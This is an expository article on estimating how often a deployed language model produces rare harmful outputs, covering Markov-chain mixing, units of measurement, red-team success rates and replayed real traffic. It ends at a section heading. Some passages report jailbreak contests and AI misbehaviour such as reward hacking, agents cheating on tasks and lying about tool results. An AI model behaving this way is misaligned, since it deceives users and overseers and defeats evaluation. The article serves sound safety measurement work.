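# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces rare harmful outputs: mixing time, dependent samples and test size

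## What a long-run rate of harmful outputs is, and the probability theory behind it

A language model is a program that generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce an acceptable reply one time and a harmful one the next. Companies test a model before they release it, partly to estimate what share of its replies will be harmful once the public is using it. A small test will detect common failures. The hard cases are failures so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably contain none, even though the released model will produce them every day.

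Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has at most a one in a thousand chance of containing an example, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce about a thousand examples daily. That volume is realistic, since OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. Larger tests reduce this mismatch but don't eliminate it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and their preregistered threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was still about 0.003%, or 30 in a million.

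### Harmful outputs, graders and rates

A harmful output is one that a grader marks as harmful under a fixed written criterion. The grader can be a person or another model, and it returns a yes or a no for each output. Criteria range from simple to detailed. In some of their experiments on dangerous chemistry, Jones and colleagues checked only whether the reply contained a particular keyword. Williams and colleagues wrote a set of instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and had GPT-5 Thinking apply them to the final reply of each conversation. They froze the instructions before comparing their forecasts with what happened after release, because changing the criterion would have changed the figures even if the model had stayed the same.

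Every published frequency therefore measures how often a grader judges outputs harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own figures come from procedures that they validated but that may be imperfect. Grading errors matter more as the harmful event gets rarer. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, and the true frequency of harm is one in a million. The grader will then flag about 11 replies per million, and about ten of them will be false alarms.

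The rate is the long-run fraction of units that contain a harmful output. The unit may be a turn (one model reply), a conversation (a sequence of turns that share a context) or a run (one complete attempt at a task by an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser). A rate can't be interpreted without its unit. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 took one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of "monitored completions", where the unit is a single piece of generated text. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a good score in training without doing the intended task), at 35.2 per 100,000 graded replies, or about one in 2,800.

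The long-run rate of harmful outputs is the limit, as $t$ grows, of the fraction of the first $t$ turns that are harmful. This limit might not exist, or it might depend on where the count begins. The theory of Markov chains gives conditions under which the limit exists and is the same for every starting point.

### A chain with two states

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, through fixed transition probabilities. Levin and Peres's textbook *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* begins with a frog that moves between two lily pads. Each morning the frog tosses a coin to decide whether to jump, and each pad's coin has its own bias. The same arithmetic applies to a very simplified conversation.

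Suppose every turn is either *ordinary* or *pressured*. In a pressured turn, the user pushes the model towards something it should refuse. After an ordinary turn, the next one is pressured with probability $p = 0.01$. After a pressured turn, the next one is ordinary with probability $q = 0.19$. The model's replies are always harmless in ordinary turns and are harmful with probability $0.001$ in pressured turns.

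Two labels are a crude description, because a model's reply depends on all the preceding text in its context. The Markov property holds only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the next step, which is a lot of information in a real conversation. A fuller description needs more states, and the theory below covers any finite number of them.

Suppose that 5% of a large collection of conversations are in the pressured state. One turn later, 81% of those are still pressured and 1% of the ordinary ones have become pressured, so the pressured share is still $0.05 \times 0.81 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. A distribution over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged is called a stationary distribution. With two states, the pressured share in it is always $p/(p+q)$. If the share starts anywhere else, its distance from 5% is multiplied by $1-p-q$, here 0.8, at every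 turn. A conversation that starts in the ordinary state therefore has a 1% chance of being pressured one turn later and about a 4.5% chance ten turns later.

A chain is irreducible if it has a positive probability of getting from any state to any other in some number of steps. Levin and Peres prove that a finite irreducible chain has exactly one stationary distribution. A chain that is not irreducible may have several closed sets of states, which it cannot leave once it enters, and the long-run rate can then depend on which set it ends up in. Levin and Peres also show that, in an irreducible chain, the stationary probability of a state is one divided by the average number of steps between visits to it. In the example, 5% of turns are pressured and one in a thousand of those is harmful, so the rate is 5 in 100,000 turns and harmful turns are 20,000 turns apart on average.

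### The ergodic theorem

Write $X_s$ for the state at step $s$, and let $f$ be a function that assigns a number to each state. To count harmful outputs, add the grader's verdict to the description of the state, and let $f$ be 1 where the verdict is "harmful" and 0 elsewhere. The average of $f$ over the first $t$ steps is then the fraction of those turns that were harmful. For a finite irreducible chain with stationary distribution $\pi$, the ergodic theorem states that, with probability 1 and from any starting point,

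$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} f(X_s)\;=\;\sum_{x} f(x)\,\pi(x).$$

The left-hand side is the fraction of harmful turns in a single history as that history grows ever longer. The right-hand side is the probability of a harmful turn under the stationary distribution. Levin and Peres summarise the idea as "time averages equal space averages", where "space" is the set of states.

They prove the result by picking any state and cutting the chain's history at each visit to it. Because the future depends only on the present state, the chain starts afresh at every cut, so the pieces between cuts are independent and have the same probability distribution. By the ordinary law of large numbers, the average number of harmful turns per piece and the average length of a piece converge to fixed values. The long-run rate is the first value divided by the second.

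A process is ergodic when its time averages converge to the same value from any starting point, and by the theorem, this holds for every finite irreducible chain. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) uses the word more narrowly, for irreducible chains that are also aperiodic, a condition discussed below.

The theorem does not show how long the average takes to get close to its limit. If both transitions in the example were a hundred times rarer, an ordinary turn would lead to a pressured one with probability 0.0001, and a pressured turn would lead back with probability 0.0019. The stationary distribution and the long-run rate would stay the same, but a tester who watched one conversation for 500 turns would see the two chains behave very differently.

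| | Fast chain | Slow chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary turn leads to a pressured one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a pressured turn leads to an ordinary one | 19 in 100 | 19 in 10,000 |
| Long-run share of pressured turns | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run rate of harmful turns | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Chance that 500 turns from an ordinary start include no pressured turn | under 1% | about 95% |
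| Mixing time (defined below) | 6 turns | 667 turns |

In the slow chain, the tester would usually see only the state in which harm never happens. The theorem still holds for that chain, but 500 turns are too few for it to be useful. Hsu and colleagues note that limit theorems of this kind give little information about behaviour over a finite time, which is all a test can observe.

### Mixing time

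Measuring how fast the chain converges requires a distance between its current distribution and its stationary distribution. The usual choice is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. If the distance between the chain's distribution at some step and the stationary distribution is 0.1, the probability of any event, including a harmful output, differs by at most 0.1 between the two.

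The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance is at most 1/4 from every starting state:

$$t_{\text{mix}} = \min\Big\{t : \max_{x}\ \max_{A}\ \big|P^t(x,A)-\pi(A)\big| \le \tfrac14\Big\},$$

where $P^t(x,A)$ is the probability that a chain started in state $x$ is in the set of states $A$ after $t$ steps. For the fast chain the worst start is the pressured state. The distance after $t$ turns is then $0.95 \times 0.8^t$, which first drops below 1/4 at the sixth turn. The same calculation for the slow chain gives 667 turns.

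Levin and Peres call the tolerance of 1/4 arbitrary, and the choice matters little even for an event with a probability of one in a million, because the distance shrinks quickly with further waiting. After $k$ mixing times, it is at most $2^{-k}$. Twenty mixing times bring it below one in a million, but the possible error is then still about as large as the event's probability. Seven more reduce the error to under 1% of that probability. These bounds cover the worst case over all events and starting states, and the probability of one particular event may settle much sooner.

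Hsu and colleagues explain that an observer has to wait a number of steps on the order of the mixing time to get a fresh draw from a chain, meaning one that behaves as if it were independent of an earlier draw. In the slow chain, two turns from the same conversation are therefore nearly independent evidence only if hundreds of turns lie between them. Neighbouring turns repeat much of the same information, which inflates the variance of any rate estimated from them.

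Some irreducible chains have no finite mixing time. One example is an agent that strictly alternates between planning steps, which are never harmful, and acting steps, which are harmful twice in a thousand. Over a long run, the fraction of harmful steps converges to one in a thousand, by the ergodic theorem. But if the run begins with planning, the probability of harm is zero at every odd-numbered step and two in a thousand at every even-numbered step, so it never converges. Such a chain is periodic, which means it can return to a state only after a number of steps that is a multiple of some integer larger than one, here two. A tester who graded every tenth step would see only acting steps or only planning steps and would report either double the true rate or zero, an error that choosing steps at random avoids.

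A chain with no such repeating pattern is aperiodic. If a finite chain is irreducible and aperiodic, its distance from the stationary distribution shrinks at least geometrically from every starting state, and its mixing time is finite. This is not guaranteed for chains with infinitely many states. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, notes that in general a finite mixing time is equivalent to geometric convergence at a single rate from all starting states, and some chains converge without having this property.

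### One long history or many separate ones

A tester can collect data for a rate in two ways. One is to follow a single history for a long time and record the fraction of its steps that are harmful, which gives a time average. The other is to start many independent histories and record the fraction that are harmful at a chosen step, which gives an average over histories. Monitoring one agent that works for weeks gives a time average. Most pre-release tests are closer to an average over histories. In the basic set-up that Jones and colleagues describe, for example, the tester draws a set of queries and takes one output from each.

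If the process is ergodic, the time average along one conversation agrees with the average over many histories, provided that those histories follow the stationary distribution when the tester looks at them. Suppose instead that one conversation in twenty is pressured throughout and the rest never are. An average over many conversations gives 5 harmful turns in 100,000. The time average is one in a thousand along a pressured conversation and zero along any other, so no single conversation, however long, has the overall rate.

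The proviso about the stationary distribution matters even when the chain is ergodic, because new conversations do not start in that distribution. In the example, they start in the ordinary state. In the slow chain, a conversation has had little time to become pressured by turn 50, so the probability of harm at that point is about 5 in a million, compared with a long-run rate of 50 in a million. Running a million such conversations instead of a thousand makes the estimate of 5 in a million more precise but does not bring it closer to 50 in a million. The right figure for a tester depends on how people use the service. If nearly all real conversations end before turn 50, the long-run rate within an endless conversation applies to hardly any user, and the relevant long-run rate is the rate across many separate conversations.

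## Choosing the unit: token, turn, conversation or whole service

A service such as ChatGPT produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens make up turns, turns make up conversations, and all users' conversations make up the service's traffic. Markov chain theory applies most directly to tokens, because a language model chooses each token with probabilities that depend only on the preceding text. But the chain of tokens is almost useless for estimating a rate of harm. The conversation is a better unit because conversations end and new ones start afresh.

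### The chain of tokens

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked out the token-level description in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. A model has a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context window of $K$ tokens, the longest input it can take. The state of the chain is the current context, so there is one state for every sequence of 1 to $K$ tokens. At each step the model draws a token and adds it to the end of the context. Once the context is $K$ tokens long, the oldest token is dropped each time a new one is added.

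With a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, the chain has $2+4+8=14$ states. From the context 01 it can move only to 010 or 011, and from 010 only to 100 or 101.

Contexts grow until they fill the window of $K$ tokens and never shrink, so shorter contexts are transient, meaning that the chain eventually leaves them for good. If every token has a positive probability at every step, the model could write any sequence of $K$ tokens next, so the chain can get from any full context to any other in exactly $K$ steps. The chain is also not periodic, because a context made of one token repeated $K$ times can be followed by itself. Zekri and colleagues conclude that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives shorter contexts zero probability, and that the chain converges to it from any prompt.

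They also bound the speed of convergence. Let $Q^n(x,y)$ be the probability that a chain started in context $x$ is in context $y$ after $n$ tokens. For $n \ge K$,

$$\big|Q^n(x,y)-\pi(y)\big| \;\le\; (1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where $\lfloor n/K\rfloor$ is the number of complete windows of text generated so far, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in $K$ steps. In every block of $K$ tokens, the chain has at least probability $\varepsilon$ of ending in any given full context, wherever it started. The gap between the most and the least favourable starting points therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ or better with each block. The bound leaves out one block because a short prompt needs up to $K$ tokens to fill the window.

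Zekri and colleagues illustrated this with the 14-state case. They trained a small model on 40 binary digits, each determined by whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd, then prompted it with every possible context to read off its transition probabilities. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, made the chain converge much faster. At a temperature of 2 it converged in about 30 steps and at 1 in about 300, but at 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

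### Why the bound is empty for real models

After $K$ steps from a full context, the chain is in one of $T^K$ full contexts, and their probabilities add up to 1. The smallest of them cannot exceed the average, so $\varepsilon \le T^{-K}$. In the 14-state model that limit is 1/8. For a model with $T = K = 100{,}000$, it is

$$T^{-K} = (10^5)^{-100{,}000} = 10^{-500{,}000}.$$

These values of $T$ and $K$ are realistic. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running a Moonshot AI model, lists a context window of a million tokens. Even GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024, has a limit of about $10^{-4{,}814}$.

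When $\varepsilon$ is this small, the right-hand side of the bound is close to $e^{-2\varepsilon n/K}$. It starts to fall noticeably only when $n$ is around $K/(2\varepsilon)$, which is at least $5\times10^{500{,}004}$ tokens. Before that it is practically 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a value that no model of realistic size can have.

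The upper bound is too large to show whether real models mix quickly or slowly. For a model that picks every token uniformly at random, $\varepsilon$ equals $T^{-K}$, the largest value possible, and the bound still allows for a mixing time of more than $10^{500{,}000}$ tokens. Yet this model reaches its stationary distribution exactly after 100,000 tokens, because the window then contains only fresh random draws. A real model could mix this quickly, or slowly like the toy model at low temperature.

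A sharper bound would not solve the more basic problem that the stationary distribution gives probability zero to every context shorter than $K$. A conversation that ends before it fills the window visits only transient states, so the token chain's long-run frequencies describe no part of it.

### What breaks the construction in deployed systems

The proofs assume that every token always has a positive probability, but many services deliberately give some tokens zero probability. In nucleus sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and never picks the others. Moonshot AI fixes this threshold at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 and does not let users change it. Xiaomi's *Model Hyperparameters* gives the same fixed value for three of the company's models in "thinking mode". Once the software excludes some tokens, some full contexts may be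 unreachable from others. In that case, $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound stays at 1, and the chain may have several stationary distributions.

Other theoretical work makes weaker claims on this point. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, builds the same chain of contexts but claims only that it has at least one stationary distribution. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats simpler models that use a fixed number of previous tokens, and proves that the chain converges if it is irreducible and aperiodic. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes both properties.

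Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is an extreme case. Pakniyat proves that a model left to run this way ends in a repeating cycle. The number of contexts is finite, so one must eventually recur, and everything after it recurs too. Different prompts can lead to different cycles, some harmful and some not, so the long-run rate of harmful outputs can depend on the prompt.

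A chat model's reply ends when the model draws a special end-of-text token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between viewing a language model as a probability distribution over finished texts and viewing it as an endless process that continues after each end-of-text token. If the process instead stays at that token forever, the token is an absorbing state, and the paper points out that the process is then not ergodic, in the sense that requires every token to stay reachable. Time averages still settle, but no harmful output can follow the end of the text, so the long-run rate of harmful output is zero for any model that is certain to stop. That rate is useless because it is zero however dangerous the model's replies are.

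A generation process is not guaranteed to stop, so this needs to be checked. Meister and colleagues construct a process whose chance of stopping halves at every step, and with probability of about 0.58 it never stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that a process is certain to stop if its chance of stopping at each position stays above a floor for that position and the floors add up to infinity. A constant floor of one in a million per token is enough.

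Much of the text in a conversation comes from users or, when the model acts as an agent, from web pages and program outputs. Pakniyat represents tool results as jumps that insert outside text into the context, and leaves their effect on errors to future work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for single replies and notes that extending it to several turns would require a model of how users respond. The transition probabilities of a conversation therefore depend on the user as well as the model, and the same model can produce harmful outputs at different rates with different users.

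The software around a model may also rewrite a long context instead of dropping its oldest token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a test setup in which the software kept only the latest round of tool messages once the context passed a threshold. This makes the context short again, which cannot happen in Zekri and colleagues' chain.

A tester could instead define a much coarser chain and estimate it from data. In one experiment in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), the states were the 645 different words that an agent based on GPT-5 nano produced. Of these, 630 were reachable from one another through observed transitions, and the paper concludes that the stationary distribution is unique. The other 15 words each appeared once and were never used as a starting point, so a tester can't learn from the data where they lead. A tester also can't infer from reachability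 how long the chain takes to mix.

### Restarting conversations

An end-of-text token absorbs the process only if nothing follows it. In a working service, new conversations keep starting, each with an empty context apart from any standing instructions. The start of each conversation can divide the service's history, just as each return to a chosen state divided a chain's history in the proof of the ergodic theorem.

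Let $L_i$ be the number of turns in conversation $i$ and $H_i$ the number of those turns that are harmful. Suppose that the pairs $(H_i, L_i)$ are independent of one another and share one distribution, with a finite average length. After $m$ conversations, the fraction of harmful turns is

$$\frac{H_1+\dots+H_m}{L_1+\dots+L_m} \;=\; \frac{\frac1m\,(H_1+\dots+H_m)}{\frac1m\,(L_1+\dots+L_m)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[H]}{\mathbb{E}[L]},$$

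because the law of large numbers applies separately to the top and the bottom. The rate per turn is the expected number of harmful turns in a conversation divided by the expected number of turns.

This is a case of the renewal-reward theorem, which Vlasiou (2014) proves in *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards* for processes that restart at random times. A cycle is the stretch between two restarts, and the long-run reward per unit of time is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected cycle length. Here a cycle is a conversation, its length is the number of turns, and its reward is the number of harmful turns. The theorem doesn't require the process to be Markov within a cycle, so the formula holds however much truncated sampling, user messages and context summaries complicate a conversation.

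The theorem also allows the reward to depend on the length of the cycle. Vlasiou gives the example of a taxi, whose fare depends on the length of the trip. Harm may depend on length too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

When the rate of harm varies with conversation length, the estimated rate per turn depends on how turns are sampled. Suppose 90% of conversations have 5 turns, each harmful with probability 1 in 100,000, and 10% have 55 turns, each harmful with probability 10 in 100,000. The average conversation has 10 turns and 0.000595 harmful ones, so the rate is 5.95 per 100,000 turns. A tester who graded one random turn from each of a random sample of conversations would get, on average, $0.9\times1+0.1\times10=1.9$ per 100,000, less than a third of the true rate. This estimate is too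 low because long conversations contain 55% of all turns but supply only 10% of the graded ones. Vlasiou derives the general effect, called the inspection paradox, in which a cycle found by picking a random moment is longer on average than a typical cycle. Here, a random turn lies in a conversation with an average length of 32.5 turns. To estimate the rate per turn, a tester can draw turns at random from the whole log, or draw conversations at random and grade every turn in them.

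### When conversations are independent

Conversations drawn independently need no mixing time between them. A tester who draws 1,000 of them has 1,000 independent pairs $(H_i, L_i)$, even if the turns inside each one mix as slowly as in the slow chain of the previous section. Slow mixing matters if the tester counts turns instead. At 50 turns per conversation, the sample holds 50,000 turns, but they may carry much less information than 50,000 independent turns would.

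Conversations can also depend on one another. One user may return to the same subject day after day, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT can now carry safety notes from one conversation into another. If a user's conversations affect one another but different users are independent, the tester can treat all of one user's conversations as a single cycle. $H$ and $L$ then become totals per user, and the same formula gives the rate per turn.

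Some conditions affect many users at once. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, spreads on social media for a week. Random draws from that week's log are independent and give a sound estimate of the week's rate of harmful outputs. But that rate may be far from the long-run rate, however many conversations the tester draws.

The whole service is the largest possible unit, and there is only one of it. Every conversation on a given day may run on the same model version with the same filters, so a tester cannot draw a second, independent service. Recording only whether the service produced any harmful reply that day is also uninformative at this scale. If a service produces a billion replies a day and one in a million is harmful, the probability of a day without a harmful reply is about $e^{-1000}$. The useful measure is the expected number of harmful replies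 a day, which is the rate per reply multiplied by the number of replies.

### Converting one rate into another

A rate per conversation is the probability that a conversation contains at least one harmful turn. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over several turns, uses a standard inequality here: this probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual turns. The rate per conversation is therefore at most the rate per turn multiplied by the average number of turns. The exact relation is

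$$\text{rate per conversation} \;=\; \frac{\text{rate per turn}\times\text{average turns per conversation}}{c},$$

where $c$ is the average number of harmful turns in a conversation that has any. If harmful turns never share a conversation, $c$ is 1 and the inequality becomes an equality. If they cluster, $c$ is larger and fewer conversations are affected. The same relation links conversations to users.

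Suppose 100,000 users each hold ten conversations of ten turns in a month, and 500 of the resulting 10 million turns are harmful. In the table's first row, each harmful turn affects a different user. In the second, each affected conversation has five harmful turns and belongs to a different user. In the third, each affected user has five such conversations.

| Pattern of harm | Per 100,000 turns | Per 100,000 conversations | Per 100,000 users in the month |
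|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Clustered within conversations | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Clustered within conversations and users | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The rate per turn is the same in every row, but the rate per user varies by a factor of 25. Calculating from the rate per turn alone and assuming independent turns gives about 50 affected conversations per 100,000 conversations and 499 affected users per 100,000 users, almost the same as the first row. In the third row, that calculation would overstate the number of affected users by a factor of 25. A tester who found 20 affected users per 100,000 and assumed one harmful turn each would make the opposite mistake, reporting 0.2 harmful turns per 100,000 turns instead of 5.

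Clustering also limits what a small risk per turn implies about a long conversation. The inequality in *TRACE* is an upper bound, so it allows small risks to accumulate but does not prove that they do, although *TRACE* takes it as evidence of accumulation. Pakniyat gives a lower bound on the chance of at least one error in a series of claims. If the chance of an error in the next claim is at least $\alpha$ whenever all earlier claims were correct, the chance of $M$ correct claims in a row is at most $(1-\alpha)^M$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100 claims, the chance of at least one error is then 9.5% or more. Strong clustering can violate the condition, because a long run of correct claims may indicate a kind of conversation in which errors are very rare.

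Published rates differ depending on whether the unit is a user or a message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are signs in users, not harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. The two rates for psychosis or mania differ by a factor of seven, though because 0.01% is rounded, the unrounded values could give anything from about 4 to 15. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, a number chosen only for illustration, a factor of seven would mean that each affected user sent about five such messages on average.

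A conversion between units is valid only if both rates use the same criterion. OpenAI also reported that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message criterion is broader, so the ratio of three between the rates does not measure clustering. Williams and colleagues graded only the final reply of each conversation. The resulting rate equals the rate per turn only if final replies are as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen turn, and it misses conversations in which only earlier replies were harmful.

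The rate to report depends on the harm. One reply with working instructions for a weapon is enough to do the damage, and a second copy in the same conversation adds little, so the rate per conversation is the natural figure. Emotional dependence builds up over many conversations, so the user is the better unit. For an agent, the matching unit is the run. A tester who samples whole conversations and records the user, the number of turns and the number of harmful turns for each can calculate the rates per turn and per conversation from the same sample. A rate per user requires a sample of users with all of their conversations over a stated period, because a random sample of conversations will usually contain only a few from any one person.

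## Choosing the inputs: red-team prompts or replayed real traffic

How often a model produces harmful outputs depends on what people send it. Testers mainly get their inputs either by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave, or by taking real conversations from an existing service and having the new model answer them. The two methods estimate different quantities, so their results can differ by a factor of a thousand.

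### The rate as an average over inputs

The input to a turn is its prefix, the part of the conversation up to the user message that the model is about to answer. Let $D(x)$ be the share of turns in real use that have prefix $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model's reply to $x$ is harmful. The rate per turn is

$$r=\sum_x D(x)\,h(x).$$

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, also define the probability of a rare output relative to a stated distribution of inputs. The probability $h(x)$ that a reply to prefix $x$ is harmful can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Most safety evaluations ignore this, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To estimate $r$, though, a tester needs only one reply per prefix, because a single reply to a prefix drawn from $D$ is harmful with probability exactly $r$. A thousand replies to the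 same prefix would give a precise estimate of $h(x)$ for that prefix but almost no information about $r$.

Suppose a service receives three kinds of prefix, and a company compares two models on it.

| Kind of prefix | Share of turns | Chance of harm, model A | Chance of harm, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday request | 98.9% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Borderline request | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
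| Skilled attack | 0.1% | 3% | 1.5% |
| **All turns** | 100% | 4.1 per 100,000 | 5.6 per 100,000 |

A test using only skilled attacks would find a harmful reply rate of 3% for model A and 1.5% for model B, so B would look twice as safe. In use, B produces over a third more harmful replies than A, because it handles borderline requests worse and such requests are ten times as common as attacks.

### What a red-team success rate estimates

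Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a grader judges successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the criterion for success, the distribution of goals that the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and access to the model. The researchers liken comparing success rates that differ in these respects to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

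The measured success rate also depends on how testers combine attempts. Suppose they make 100 attempts at each goal, count the goal as reached if any attempt works, and have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. They will reach about 63% of the goals if every attempt has the same chance, but only 1% if attempts always work for one goal in 100 and never for the others. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect with 100 harmful prompts. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate per attempt, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how success rates were distributed across prompts.

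Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists current results of this kind. Its chemical misuse benchmark gives the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, so Gray Swan's attacks succeeded about four times as often against Neon.

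The 1.4% rate applies only to these attacks, not to all of Astra's replies or even to all its replies about chemistry. To find how much these attacks add to the rate of harmful replies in use, a tester would have to multiply 1.4% by the share of real turns that contain such attacks. If that share were one in 10,000, they would add 0.14 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, and if it were one in a million, they would add 0.0014. The tracker does not give the share, and attackers may change their habits once a model is public.

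Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 messages (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The success rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Contestants can adjust their attacks after each failure, and Gray Swan has paid them more than $1 million in prizes across its contests. The results show what determined attackers can achieve, but the messages are not a random sample of what ordinary users send, and a longer contest or a different group of contestants could produce another percentage from the same models.

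Tests without attackers can have the same limitation. Gray Swan measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each scenario therefore counts for 4% of the score, however common that kind of task is in real work.

Williams and colleagues directly compare difficult prompts with real use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test consists of real user prompts that previously led models to misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on that test with its measured rates after release.

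| Kind of content | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Harmful replies in use, per 100,000 | Test result divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single conversion factor would turn the test results into rates in use. The test result for violence is two and a half times that for sexual content, but its rate in use is only an eighth as high.

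### When reweighting can repair a skewed sample

A tester can sometimes correct for unrepresentative inputs. Suppose that prefix $x$ has probability $R(x)$ of appearing in the test, instead of $D(x)$. If each harmful reply counts with weight $D(x)/R(x)$, the expected result is

$$\sum_x R(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{R(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x D(x)\,h(x)=r.$$

The correction requires known weights, and every prefix that can lead to harm must have some chance of being in the test.

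Both conditions hold when the tester skews the sample deliberately. For example, a filter might flag 1% of the prefixes in a log as risky. The tester could replay all the flagged prefixes and one in 100 of the others, chosen at random. Each harmful reply to an unflagged prefix would then count 100 times. The estimate is correct on average even if the filter is poor, because the tester set the sampling probabilities. Importance sampling uses the same principle to study events too rare to count directly.

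The weights for red-team prompts are unknown, because nobody knows how likely a red team was to write a particular prompt or how often users will send it. Sorting prompts into broad kinds, as in the earlier table, helps only if the red team's attacks succeed about as often as real users' attacks of the same kind. Red-teamers are professionals, so their attacks probably succeed more often.

Missing inputs are a worse problem. If the test leaves out prefixes that make up a share $m$ of real turns, and nothing is known about how the model handles them, the true rate could be higher than the estimate by up to $m$. Leaving out 0.1% of turns could therefore mean missing up to 100 harmful replies per 100,000, which is about GPT-5.4's entire rate for sexual content. These gaps are hard to anticipate because some failures appear only across the full range of real use, as Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering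 unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*.

A tester who can't calculate weights could try to use past models to learn how test results convert to rates in use. Williams and colleagues did this for nine kinds of disallowed content. For each kind, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of three earlier models' Challenging Prompts results and rates in use, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. For violence, the prediction was 12.1 per 100,000, close to the actual 13.7. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with fraud, the prediction was 0.7 and the actual rate was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the relationship may not hold for the next model.

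### Replaying real traffic

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, needs no weights because it samples from real use. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
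4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The resulting frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Their study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool results. The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

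The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the data they would check the forecasts against. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

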